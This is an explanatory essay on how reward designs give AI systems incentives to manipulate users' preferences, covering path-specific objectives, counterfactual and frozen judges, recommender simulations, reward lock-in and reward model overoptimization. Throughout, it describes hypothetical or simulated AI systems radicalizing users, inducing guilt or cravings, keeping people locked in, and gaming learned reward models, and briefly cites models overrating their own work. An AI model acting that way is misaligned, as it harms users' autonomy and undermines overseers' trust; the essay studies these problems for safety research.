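In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare counterfactual reward functions with direct learning. A direct learner treats everything the person says or does as evidence about one fixed, intended reward function. One example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 proposal in which an AI infers a person's goal while helping with it. The AI can't change the intended function, because by definition that function doesn't depend on what the AI does.

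Both designs leave the agent with a reason to seek information. Under assumptions like those for current-reward-function optimization, a direct learner's only instrumental goal regarding the evidence is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. A counterfactual agent may have an incentive to make its actual reward function more informative about the hypothetical one. The incentive to seek information is usually an advantage. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to them as soon as possible. It can also plan for several goals the user might turn out to have, which may make it more careful about side effects. But the same incentive could lead an agent to interrogate someone by force.

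Direct learning also needs a rule for how likely a person with given preferences is to say or do each thing. The AI never observes the intended reward function, so it can't learn this rule from data, and the designer has to supply it. Designers commonly assume that people act more or less rationally toward their goals, but this doesn't describe someone the AI has misled. If the AI accidentally converted Bob and he then asked for conspiracy posts, it would treat the request as evidence that he had wanted them all along.

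The counterfactual design avoids this rule, provided that the AI can learn how people form their judgments and that people form them the same way in the hypothetical world as in the real one. But Everitt and colleagues note that the AI may disregard a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Many corrections are of this kind, because people often correct an AI after seeing it do something they dislike, and if the safe policy is to do nothing, they would have had nothing to correct.

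As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest letting people replace the learning process and having the agent plan as if no replacement will happen, so that it has no reason to resist one. If the estimate of the hypothetical person goes wrong, the user can switch to a process that uses the current reward function. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so making one uninfluenceable requires settling a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

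### Scoring an action without its effect on the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes the idea from reward functions to any part of the world that an AI should not use as a tool. It calls such a part "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical even to rank them. The designer splits the world into a delicate part $Z$, such as the person's preferences, and the rest, $S$. Unlike in much work on reward tampering, $Z$ can affect $S$.

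To score an action $a$, the designer also chooses a default action $\bar a$ and a policy $\pi$ that stands in for the agent's later behavior. The path-specific objective is then

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

which is the total reward if the agent takes $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterward, while $Z$ develops as it would have after $\bar a$. The calculation has three steps:

1. Predict how the person's preferences would develop after the default action.
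2. Predict what the action under consideration does to everything else, with the preferences following the course from step 1.
3. Add up the rewards along that mixed course of events.

In a causal influence diagram, this removes every path, direct or indirect, from the agent's action to the preferences. The action then cannot affect reward through the preferences, so the agent has no incentive to control them. The objective does not penalize the agent for changing the preferences, but it gives no credit for any reward the change would bring.

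Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way always works and gives a reward of 1. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the path. The person's position is the delicate part of the state. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward itself but opens the short way.

| Plan | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
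|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Barge, then take the short way | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The path-specific score uses a forecast in which the person always stays on the path, so the short way counts as blocked even if the agent pushes them off. The agent therefore takes the long way, although the score includes no penalty for pushing people into rivers. To check the result, the researchers scored both agents with a measure that subtracts 11 for such a push. The ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent scores 1.

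Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. At the next step it took the new situation as given and used the short route, which raised its average payoff to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty included. They regard this flexibility as desirable because the agent adapts to changes in the world. It is less clearly desirable when the change is to a person's preferences. An AI that changed someone by accident would then benefit from the change, and this objective gives it no reason to help the person out of the river.

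### Earlier designs as special cases

The designer has to specify how the person's preferences would have developed without the AI. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to do this and show that several earlier proposals amount to one of them.

| How the designer sets the preferences $n$ steps ahead | Formula | Designs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hold them at a recorded value | $\bar z = z_t$ | Frozen preference models, current-reward-function optimization |
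| Apply a simple rule for how they tend to change | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | None of the designs discussed here |
| Simulate them under a default policy $\bar\pi$ | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | Counterfactual reward functions, decoupled approval |

A frozen preference model learns a person's preferences once and scores everything by them, while current-reward-function optimization records the preferences again at every step. Ordinary reinforcement learning also fits the scheme, as the case where the preferences are those that actually develop under the agent's own policy.

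Decoupled approval differs from the others because its default policy is the AI's own policy, so the rater still lives with the AI's usual behavior. This is why decoupling failed to protect Bob once the AI exposed him more than half the time. A reference policy that leaves people alone would have kept the original Bob as the judge, but it would have required predicting what he would say.

### Two simulated recommenders

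Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender system that other researchers had built. It had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A click earned the recommender 1 point and made that type of user more likely to return. By assumption, users also grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. A population of small neural networks learned to make the recommendations, and every 10 steps copies of the best networks replaced the worst. This selection favored networks that made their users more predictable.

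The researchers protected the users' preferences but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They changed the score used for selection so that it relied on imputed preferences, and tried all three ways of setting them. Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. Accuracy was similar, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. Simulating the preferences under random recommendations worked slightly better than the two simpler methods.

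Preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random and the recommender wasn't learning. An accurate recommender often shows people the same topics, and in this simulation this repetition alone strengthens their taste for those topics. Removing the incentive to change people made the system safer only to the extent that unintended changes were harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

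Their simulator gave them direct access to users' preferences, but a real company sees only clicks. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to use past behavior to model how preferences change. The model takes the lists of items a user saw and the choices they made, and estimates their next preferences. Training adjusts these estimates until they predict the user's next choices well. Designers can then simulate how the same user would respond to a recommender that nobody has deployed.

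The experiment used 10,000 simulated histories of 10 steps each, three quarters of them for training. Each user had a preference vector $u_t$, and the value of choosing item $x_t$ was $u_t^\top x_t$. The researchers compared users' actual preferences with two baselines that they considered reasonably safe. One was the user's initial preferences, $u_0$. The other was the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, which the researchers called natural preference shifts. The penalized recommender maximized the sum of all three evaluations:

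$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(x_t^\top u_t + x_t^\top u_0 + x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right)\right]$$

The table shows the results when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. Each number is a total over a user's history, and the sums may differ slightly because of rounding.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
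| Short horizon, ordinary | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, ordinary | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by pushing users toward preferences that made them easier to predict. Judged by their initial preferences, the content it gave them had about zero value. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might not consider a small loss. The penalized recommender's high sum is unsurprising because it was trained to maximize that sum. The individual columns are more informative because they show what it gained and what it gave up.

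When the recommenders trained only on the learned model of users, the one with the penalty still did better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the ordinary recommender. But the learned model estimated the ordinary recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value. The model ranked the two correctly but underestimated the harm by a lot, so a designer could have used it to choose between recommenders but not to certify one as safe.

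Carroll and colleagues had set up the simulation to reward manipulation. They also assumed they knew how preferences turn into choices. Some such assumption is necessary because different preferences can produce the same clicks. In their tests, the method still worked when this assumption was moderately wrong, but real people's tastes also depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulated users didn't have.

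Existing users are also difficult to handle because earlier recommenders have already influenced them. Carroll and colleagues propose using one network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later behavior, and a second to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. No data can confirm the result for any particular person, because each person has lived through only one of the two histories.

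### What would have happened instead?

Every estimate of an uninfluenced person depends on a choice of inaction policy, meaning what counts as the AI doing nothing. If a recommender does nothing, the user might see a blank screen, the newest posts, random posts or a competitor's app. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline was a person who could survey all the content and fully control how their own tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they used random recommendations instead. In their simulation, users with a random recommender drifted the opposite way from users with the trained ones. A random recommender also influences users, even if it pursues no goal.

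Research on side effects, meaning damage an agent does on the way to its goal, has a related problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that lose points when the world departs from some baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would be irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without the robot. A tutoring system under the same penalty might have a reason to make its students forget what it taught them.

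Path-specific objectives avoid these two incentives because they don't penalize the person's actual state. But it still matters when the inaction begins. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on, and following both futures far enough to catch delayed effects. This removes the AI's reason to undo good work. With preferences, however, any influence the AI has already had becomes part of the new baseline. Starting the comparison before the AI's deployment would exclude that influence, but the designer would have to estimate the preferences of a hypothetical person who has been diverging from the real one for years.

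Chance events make the estimate less certain still. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, uses a whole distribution of inaction outcomes, because a single simulated one means little when small differences grow quickly. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues do the same for preferences. Writing $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for the inaction policy, their natural-shifts objective is

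$$U_{NS} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\; r_t(\theta)$$

Each possible version of the person judges step $t$, weighted by how likely that version would have been without the AI. Suppose that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, but would recover after one step without it. The first conspiracy post he is shown then scores +100 and each later one scores −100, so the best policy shows him one post and stops. Under initial reward, every post would score +100, so the best policy would keep him converted indefinitely.

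Natural change is not always good, however. Suppose that Bob starts out uninterested but has a friend who, with probability $q$, would have converted him by some later step. An exposure at that step then scores

$$100q - 100(1-q) = 200q - 100$$

If $q$ is above one half, the AI gains by showing Bob the posts. As the formula stands, this is true even if the friend never turns up, because the weights come from a forecast, not from what happened. The estimated judge would then approve of converting Bob even though he actually still objects.

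Carroll and colleagues add that under this objective, the AI gives up on helping people improve beyond what they would have managed alone, and that the objective can still reward influence when the natural self wants something that requires changing the person. They also tried maximizing real-time reward while forbidding any departure from the natural evolution. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy was then to do nothing.

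### Why experiments can't settle it

Even with an agreed inaction policy, experiments generally can't measure a path-specific effect that lasts more than one step. Suppose a recommended post leads Bob to join a forum. Membership increases his clicks directly, because he follows links there, and also changes his views, which increases his clicks further. The objective depends on how much Bob would click if he had joined the forum but his views had developed as if he hadn't. No experiment can observe this, because Bob can't both join and not join. Farquhar and colleagues draw on a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that identifies when this problem arises. Designers can avoid it by using a simulator, or by adding assumptions about how the two courses of events relate. Inaccurate estimates of how the user's views would have developed without the AI still remove the incentive to change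 those views, provided that the estimates don't depend on the agent's action, but the judge may then be someone the user would never have become.

Experiments can answer the simpler question of how a group of people changes, on average, without a system. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomized study in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. Such a trial could check a model's forecast for a whole population, but not for one user. Even then, the people who left Facebook still lived among people who used it, so the study doesn't show how they would have changed if nobody had used it.

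Kanwal and Tran doubt that a neutral baseline exists. They review decades of research suggesting that people form preferences by acting, using tools and answering questions, so even asking people what they want can change what they want. On this view, influence is unavoidable and not necessarily bad, and a rule that compares every action with inaction will often just favor inaction. They propose instead to let an AI pursue a person's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change that person, such as a cap on how much the person would regret the result. That limit uses the person's final preferences, which the AI can influence, so a thorough conversion of Bob would satisfy it. Kanwal and Tran want other limits to guard against manipulation, and those limits would have to distinguish manipulation from legitimate change without a neutral baseline.

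## Does a frozen judge remove every reason to change the person?

A designer can score an AI by a person's preferences as they stand now, as they stood at the start, or as they would have been without the AI. In each case the action under evaluation can't alter the judge, so the judge is in that sense frozen. It is tempting to conclude that the AI then has no reason to change the person and will leave them alone, but that runs together three separate claims:

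- The AI can't gain by changing the judge that scores it.
- The AI can't gain by changing the person in any other way.
- The AI won't change the person.

Freezing the judge ensures only that the AI can't gain by changing the judge, and even that takes some care. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets. The model has to predict what users would click if they still held their original opinions. If developers train it on ordinary browsing data, its predictions may include the effect of earlier posts on users' opinions, and the recommender can then still gain from that effect. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's *Counterfactual control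 incentives* (2021) points out that learning from one post per user would leave little training data and might make the recommendations much worse.

### The route through the person's own conduct

Suppose that the judge really is frozen. The initial-reward objective adds up $r_t(\theta_0)$, the original person's score for what happens at each step. But what happens depends partly on what the person does, and people act on the preferences they have at the time:

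$$a_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to \text{the person's conduct} \to s_{t+2} \to r_{t+1}(\theta_0)$$

No arrow enters $\theta_0$, but a path still runs from the action through the person's preferences to a reward. Bob's example did not show this path because nothing in his world could change except his mind.

Take an assistant that helps a user get fit. The developer scores it by the user's present wish for fitness, at one point per workout. With ordinary reminders, the user works out three times a week. The assistant could instead spend the first week making the user crave exercise, for example with messages that make rest days feel like failures. The user manages only one workout that week, but six in every week after it. (The numbers are invented.)

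| Weeks counted | Ordinary reminders | Creating a craving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 19 |
| 12 | 36 | 67 |

Over $H$ weeks, the assistant scores $3H$ if it leaves the user's preferences alone and $6H-5$ if it changes them, so changing them scores higher when $H$ is at least 2. The judge stays the same throughout, with each workout worth one point. The assistant gains because the new preferences lead to more of what the user originally wanted.

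This breaks the privacy assumption in the proof by Everitt and colleagues, which is that a reward function affects the world only through the AI's own actions. A stored program that counts workouts meets this assumption because it does nothing else. A frozen record of a person's judgment also only grades, so the proof can hold for it. But the living person, who no longer grades anything, still acts. They are now part of the AI's environment, and the AI has the same reason to use their cravings as to use anything else that affects the score.

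A designer might try to put the user's objection to manipulation into the score. Penalizing specific tactics, such as guilt-inducing messages, covers only those that someone has thought of in advance. Penalizing any change in the user's preferences is more general, but it needs a reward function that scores the change from one evaluative state to another. Carroll and colleagues leave such functions out of their model, though they think including them might capture personal autonomy better. Such a function would violate another of the proof's assumptions, that the reward is state-based. It would also give the assistant a reason to keep the user from changing, even when the user had good reasons of their own to change.

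The alternative is to freeze the conduct as well as the judge. A path-specific objective does this by using a forecast of the workouts the user would do if their preferences had followed their default course. The craving plan then scores one point in the first week and three in each later week, for a total of $3H-2$, always two points less than ordinary reminders. Farquhar and colleagues treat a frozen preference model as a special case of their method. That is right for the recommender, whose reward is the original user's predicted clicks, but not for the fitness assistant if its reward comes from judging the changed user's workouts by the original user's standards. To get the stronger protection, the developer would have to stop using the workout log as a source of reward, because it records what the changed user did.

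### Charlie's water and Derek's poems

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the same route with a numerical example that they admit is implausible. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one. The AI can do nothing, or it can make him anxious about dehydration so that he raises his target to three or four.

| | Charlie's target | What he drinks | Daily score by his original preferences | Daily score by his preferences at the time |
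|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Made anxious | 3 | 2 | 0 | −5 |

Under initial reward, the best policy is to raise Charlie's target to three. He then drinks exactly what he originally wanted to, but he worries about it and still misses his target.

Their better-known case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life. An AI scored by his initial ambition does best by getting him to write and then encouraging him indefinitely. Once he is a poet, Derek rates his life at −10 per step, so twenty steps total −200 by his preferences at that time, while the original judge sees an ambition fulfilled. Carroll and colleagues add that one can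 construct similar examples in which the later person is arbitrarily unhappy.

Real-time reward, one of the usual alternatives, led the AI to convert Bob but leads it to leave Derek alone, because the reward includes Derek's later unhappiness. A myopic AI, which plans only one step ahead, still pushes him toward poetry. Using a judge estimated from the life he would have led without the AI doesn't protect him either, because in that life he would have kept wanting to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues mark encouraging him as undesirable, but they say that this is a moral judgment and that readers may disagree.

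A frozen judge can also give an AI a reason to hold someone in place. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking video game in which a robot and a person make soup together. The person enjoys delivering finished plates and has no interest in handling onions. However, people in this game come to like whatever they do. If $\theta$ is the weight that the person puts on onions, each onion they deliver moves it halfway to 1:

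$$\theta_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\theta_t)$$

A single onion would move the person from 0 to one half. They would then want to spend more time on onions and less on plates, but their original preferences give onions no credit of their own. So a robot that maximizes initial reward blocks the person's way to the pot, even when adding the onion would raise the team's score. This blocking is an early form of lock-in that involves no persuasion.

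### Two definitions of an incentive

Whether a frozen judge leaves "an incentive to influence" depends on which definition one uses. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$, which here is the person's preferences. It exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}\,]$$

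The right-hand side is the expected score under the optimal policy. The left-hand side is the expected score when everything runs as it would under that policy, except that $X$ takes the value that decision $d$ would have given it. Comparing the two sides shows whether the AI's score would change if it could choose its effect on the person's preferences separately from its other effects.

That wording fixed a problem with an earlier definition, which required only that the agent would benefit from controlling a variable. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could bring that about. Their replacement counts only effects the agent's decision can have.

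Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, which also counts side effects, requires every optimal policy to give the person a different future from the one under inaction:

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy.

The two definitions can disagree about the same design. The table applies both to initial reward.

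| Case | Would a different effect on the person's preferences change the score? | Does every best policy change the person, compared with inaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, not yet converted | No | No |
| Bob, already converted when the AI arrives | No | Yes |
| Charlie and his water | Yes | Yes |
| A keen runner whom the AI does best to leave alone | Yes | No |

The already converted Bob values each conspiracy post at +100, so the AI shows him posts at every step. His later state of mind doesn't affect those scores, so by the causal-path definition the AI has no incentive to control it. But he would have recovered if the AI had done nothing, so by the other definition it has an incentive to influence him. The keen runner's enthusiasm produces the workouts that the AI gets credit for, and an AI that spoiled it would lose points, so the causal-path definition finds an incentive here. The other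 definition finds none, because the AI's best policy is to do nothing, which leaves the runner uninfluenced.

A developer who announces that a product has no incentive to influence its users could therefore mean two different things. The causal-path definition concerns whether the objective makes people's preferences useful to the AI, and it is the better guide to what a more capable system might try to exploit. The comparison with inaction is more informative for someone in Bob's position, although it is difficult to say what inaction would have been. A later version of Carey and colleagues' paper adds the "impact incentive", which is closer to the comparison with inaction and also covers predictable side effects.

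Derek's case requires distinguishing a change the AI uses from a change that is only a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intends to cause an effect if it would be content to choose a different policy were that effect guaranteed to happen anyway. Suppose that Charlie's target were certain to rise to three by itself. The AI could then leave him alone and get the same score, so it was raising his target on purpose. Now suppose that Derek were certain to come to dislike poetry. The AI would still have to get him writing, since his dislike earns it nothing. It therefore intends the poems and not the dislike, though this makes Derek no better off.

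### Influence that earns nothing

An AI may still change a person even when it gains nothing from the change. Armstrong and Gorman's post shows how this can happen systematically. In their example, a mobile game company uses an AI to choose opponents for new players and wants those players to buy things. Two swords are equally good, but one is flashy and expensive. A player who loses to someone with the flashy sword comes to overrate it and buys it. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designer scores the AI by what a player would have bought based on their original ranking of the swords.

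This works if both opponents teach the player the same true lesson, that a sword is useful. The player with the original ranking would buy the cheaper sword either way, so the AI gains nothing from the flashy one. But suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of players who face the flashy opponent learn the lesson, and only 50% of those who face the plain one do. If the plain sword costs \$5, the AI scores $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ for the flashy opponent and $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ for the plain one, so it always picks the flashy opponent. The real players, whose ranking has changed, then pay \$20. The AI isn't rewarded for misleading them, but it acts as it would if that were its aim.

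In the comments on the post, one of the researchers behind the criticized design agreed that the absence of a control incentive doesn't make a variable safe from influence. They had added the word "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Another commenter considered holding the player's knowledge fixed as well. Each variable the designer holds fixed makes the AI worse at its job, and with enough of them fixed, the AI may be no more useful than choosing opponents at random.

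Farquhar and colleagues compare the problem to the difference between security and safety in computing. Making people type a project's name before they delete it prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, whereas a secret password guards against both. Removing the incentive to change people is like stopping the attacker. Accidents can still happen, and a recommender can easily cause harmful ones. The posts that interest a user most now may also be the ones that radicalize them. One example can show that a system is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues don't know how to prove that a system is stable. In their simulation, users kept drifting after the incentive was removed.

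Another problem is that the proofs describe the best policy for a given score, but a trained network may have learned something else. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave the name "outer alignment" to the question of whether the training process rewards the right thing, and "inner alignment" to the question of what the trained model itself pursues. Everitt and colleagues say their paper on reward tampering deals only with outer alignment.

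A frozen judge does little to remove habits that a model already has. Training makes a behavior more or less common depending on how its average score compares with the alternative's. If influencing the person scores exactly the same on average as not influencing them, training doesn't change how often the model does it. A model that learned to flatter in earlier training would lose the habit only if flattery happened to lower its score.

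Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found model behavior that didn't depend on a reward. Africa and Ting's model appeared to keep overrating its summaries even when the ratings earned it no reward. MONA's loan model kept its hints implicit even when a coding mistake rewarded openness. When Sharma and colleagues used a roughly neutral reward model to select answers, disempowering replies stayed about as common. None of these experiments used a frozen judge or found a model with a goal of changing people, but they make it unsafe to infer from the reward alone how a model will treat its users.

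### What removing the direct incentive still achieves

Defenders of frozen judges can accept all of this and reply that systematic pressure to change people is worse than an occasional accidental change. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a simulated recommender with this direct incentive consistently learned to polarize its users. Training of that kind searches for whatever change in people earns the most reward, so a better search should find more effective manipulation. Everitt and colleagues claim that their designs keep working against reward tampering however capable the agent becomes, which nobody can claim for a filter that has to recognize each manipulative message.

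A case from the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post shows what the defenders have in mind. A site shows a user a chain of five links. The user follows a link to a post about cats with probability 0.5, and otherwise leaves. For a first post about pandas the probability is only 0.4, but anyone who reads it becomes so fond of pandas that they follow every later panda link. Working out the expected clicks gives:

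| Chain of links | Counting the change of opinion | Holding the original opinion fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender scored by actual clicks shows pandas, and more than doubles its clicks by changing what the user likes. When the score instead holds the user's original opinion fixed, the recommender shows cats. The designer didn't need to know that panda posts were habit-forming, or to have any view on whether people should like pandas.

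The same commenter added that if every available post changes opinions, the user's opinions will change whatever the AI chooses. The commenter therefore prefers to say that such designs suppress an incentive rather than remove it. "Suppress" seems the better word for the side effects. A more serious limit on the defenders' reply is that the AI can still score better by changing how people act, and that pressure is as systematic as it was before. How much of it remains depends on the product. A feed can score its posts by an original user's predicted clicks and largely ignore what the real user does next. For a tutor, a fitness coach or a therapy chatbot, what the user does next is the result the developer wants to reward.

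## What goes wrong as a stored judgment ages, and can it be renewed?

Storing a judgment protects it from the AI's influence, but also prevents it from reflecting anything else that happens later. It can go out of date because the facts have changed, the person has changed, or the AI now does things that nobody had in mind when the person gave the judgment.

It can be hard to tell from the outside why a person's judgment has changed. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. Her new request would look the same whether her health had improved, she had decided to care less about her diet, or the assistant had learned to soothe her worries because that left her more satisfied.

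Outdated facts are the easiest problem to fix, provided that the stored judgment is about outcomes. If a developer has stored that someone wants a good return on their savings, the developer needn't ask them again when a bank cuts its interest rate. But if the developer stored their approval of that bank's account, the approval is wrong from the day of the cut. A frozen copy of a person's evaluative state $\theta$ is harder to update because it mixes old beliefs with old preferences.

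### Keeping Bob converted

The initial-reward objective protects Bob from conspiracy posts only if the developer records his judgment before his conversion. If the developer records it afterward, the AI's best policy is to keep him converted. If Bob then recovers by chance, he objects to the posts, but they still score +100 under his stored judgment, so the best policy is to convert him back.

Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", which describes whole societies stuck with one set of values, and apply it to a single person whose way of judging things an AI unnaturally keeps from changing.

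Lock-in can happen even if no one manipulated the person beforehand. Carroll and colleagues imagine a developer who learns a therapy client's reward model while the client still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then trains a chatbot against that model over long simulated conversations. The chatbot will probably encourage those patterns, even if the client would have questioned them later. People go to therapy to change, but that change scores poorly under the stored judgment.

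The cost to the later person has no limit. Suppose that Bob recovers with probability $p$ between one exposure and the next, and that a recovered Bob rates an exposure at $-D$. The initial-reward score is 100 per step whatever $D$ is. By his preferences at the time, the average per step is

$$100(1-p) - Dp$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $D = 100$, this comes to +80, so on average the arrangement still looks good. With $D = 10{,}000$ it comes to −910, although the AI behaves the same way in both cases. Carroll and colleagues object to an AI that would keep someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal the person no longer holds, even though they don't treat real-time satisfaction as the correct standard.

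### How a reward model wears out

A learned reward model can become less reliable even if the facts and the person stay the same. Developers usually fit it to comparisons between answers that an AI gave before training, and training then moves the AI toward answers unlike those. If the longer answer was always better in those comparisons, the reward model learns to favor length, and the AI keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

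*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this example and reports the early measurements. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a person, so they could get the "true" score of any answer. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. When they optimized language models against these smaller models, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

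They measured how far training had moved a language model by its KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of its answers differ from those at the start. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the learned reward model helps, and $\beta$ how quickly it becomes misleading. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and training past that point makes the AI worse. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they stayed useful for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

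Some newer methods train the AI directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods well, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem.

More recent work asks how much training a given stock of judgments can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive that with $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

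$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the number of comparisons, $M$, limits the gain, and optimizing further risks over-optimization. Tests of the dependence on $M$ used a simulated judge with 70 billion parameters and reward models with up to 4 billion. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gain, even when random noise reversed a third of the judge's choices. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the finding that the gain grows slowly with $M$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

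A developer would also find it harder to stop in time than the researchers did, because the researchers located each peak by checking the true score. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves come from models too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, so the pattern may not hold for stronger models.

### What fresh labels repair

All the comparisons in the 2026 experiment were between answers from the untrained model. Collecting many more such comparisons at the start therefore keeps a reward model usable only a little longer. The alternative is to collect judgments later, on the answers the AI has begun to give.

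Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. Every stage contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the stages add up to

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The refreshes add $\beta d \log k$ to the true score. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, which can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

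Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested renewing the judgments over four rounds with small models. In each round, a simulated judge chose between the AI's latest answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the researchers retrained the reward model and then the AI. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but most of the gains had leveled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Pooling the judgments from every round worked better than using only the newest.

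A new judgment does not by itself undo what the AI learned from the old one. When the researchers started each round of training from the previous round's model, a model that had already over-optimized usually failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice.

These results are too optimistic for a person the AI has been influencing, because the simulated judge never changed. Such a person's old labels don't cover the AI's current behavior, and new labels that do cover it come from someone whose judgment has changed. Pooling the two sets would mix conflicting judgments. If Bob rates conspiracy posts at −100 in one round and +100 in the next, the pooled labels make him look indifferent.

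### When a refresh records the influence

Carroll and colleagues point out that periodic retraining may not end lock-in, because the locked-in person may repeat the same preference. If a developer asks the converted Bob again, he will say that he wants the posts, and the developer will then be evaluating the AI by a judgment that the AI influenced.

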